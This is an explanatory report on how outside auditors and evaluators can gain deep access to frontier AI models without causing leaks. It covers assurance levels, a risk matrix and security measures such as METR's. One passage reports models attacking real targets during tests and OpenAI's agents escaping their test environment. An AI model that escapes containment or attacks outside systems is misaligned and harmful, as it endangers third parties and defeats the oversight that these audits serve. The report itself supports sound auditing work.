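Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

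Auditors need broader access to support broader claims, as the gap in Anthropic's filtering of contractor traffic shows. An auditor who tested the public product could have truthfully reported that its biological weapons filters worked. To claim that Anthropic filtered all its traffic, the auditor would have needed to see where the filters were running, and might then have found the gap.

Full access to a model does not guarantee a high assurance level. An evaluator could have the model's weights and gradients but no way to confirm that the company later released the same model. The investigators at OpenAI found a way to check whether their transcripts were complete, but an auditor needs many such checks before it can stop relying on what a company tells it.

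Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. This would be useful because companies often update models and filters within weeks of an audit. The researchers also recommend a body, like the one that oversees company accountants in the United States, that could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation. This could make it less risky for an auditor to disappoint the company paying it.

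### Does access make theft more likely?

A company can object that every outsider with deep access might leak its secrets or have a password stolen. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined this risk for RUSI, a British defense think tank. They held three workshops and heard from 39 experts, some from AI companies. Google, which has an interest in how much access such a framework recommends, supported the project.

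Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. This table shows some of the ratings, with a dash where the risk does not apply.

| Access | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
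| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Internal test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because someone could use it to add a backdoor or remove the safeguards. Even queries carry some risk of theft, since a competitor can collect a model's answers and train a copy on them. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this to its models. But ordinary customers can query a released model too, so evaluators add little to that risk unless they have an early or less restricted version.

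The high rating for theft through reading a model's internals needs a similar qualification. The matrix puts weights and activations in the same row, but outright theft is mainly a danger when someone can copy the weights. An evaluator who studies activations through an interface, while the weights stay on the company's servers, poses a smaller but still real risk. Researchers have worked out parts of a model's design from token probabilities, and deeper access could reveal more.

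Hurel and colleagues stress that the ratings are indicative and that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their examples also include few leaks by evaluators. The closest is Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta sent to approved researchers in 2023 and which soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. That leak is a strong argument against giving outsiders copies of the weights, but a much weaker one against access through a controlled interface. A company's own staff can also leak its secrets. In another of the examples, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI secrets.

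The matrix mainly covers what people might do with access and does not rate the danger that caused the most trouble in 2026, which was models attacking real targets during tests. This happened in both the UK institute's exercise and the ones Irregular built for Anthropic, all of which gave models a route to the internet. Outside testing can therefore put other people's computers at risk even if nobody steals anything. Keeping tests inside the company would not solve this, because OpenAI's agents escaped from its own test environment.

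### Remedies in use and remedies still on paper

Some of the proposed protections are already routine, while others have barely left the research stage.

| Protection | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Work on the company's premises | In use, for example by METR at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| An interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers | In use for queries and sometimes for retraining or token probabilities, but mostly proposed for white-box access |
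| Vetting, codenames and restricted logins | In use at METR, with no common standard for all evaluators |
| Confidentiality agreements | In use, on terms that vary by company |
| Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs | Mostly proposed for large models |
| A security check that every evaluator must pass | Proposed by Hurel and colleagues |

Working on site makes it harder for evaluators to remove material, and the company can let them read a sensitive document without giving them a copy. The company also controls the room, the computers and the visiting hours. The investigators at OpenAI, for example, had only six days there.

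A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that could run an evaluator's analysis on a model without showing the evaluator the weights or showing the company the test questions. Cryptographic proofs could let a company show that a statement about its model or data is true without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models. Existing enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

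Simpler measures can prevent many ordinary leaks. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, logs of each session, and logins that expire when the work ends. They also want agreements that require evaluators to destroy data afterward and report any breach. OpenAI already vets outside cybersecurity researchers before giving them less restricted models, but that program does not cover other kinds of evaluation.

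In February 2026, METR described how it protects sensitive information. It runs background checks and sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. New staff practice answering awkward questions without revealing anything confidential. Staff must log in with approved hardware, and researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. METR also records slips and near misses, takes advice from outside security experts, and arranges tests or audits at least once a year.

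These measures answer much of the objection to giving a well-run evaluator the access in AL1 and AL2. Charnock and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AL2, which they consider feasible for companies. But smaller evaluators may struggle to afford the measures, and a demanding security standard could leave companies with only a few approved organizations to choose from. Public funding for security would help, as would letting small teams share a secure facility.

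Some confidentiality rules also protect companies from embarrassment. METR tells its staff to base comments about AI developers on public information and to avoid sweeping judgments, such as that a company has nothing close to a given ability, except in official communications. These rules prevent accidental leaks, since even a vague remark can reveal what an unreleased model can do. They also often prevent the people who know most about a company's models from correcting misleading public claims. SB 53 lets a company's risk staff take serious concerns to the attorney general without breaking a contract, but this protection covers only the developer's employees, not outside evaluators.
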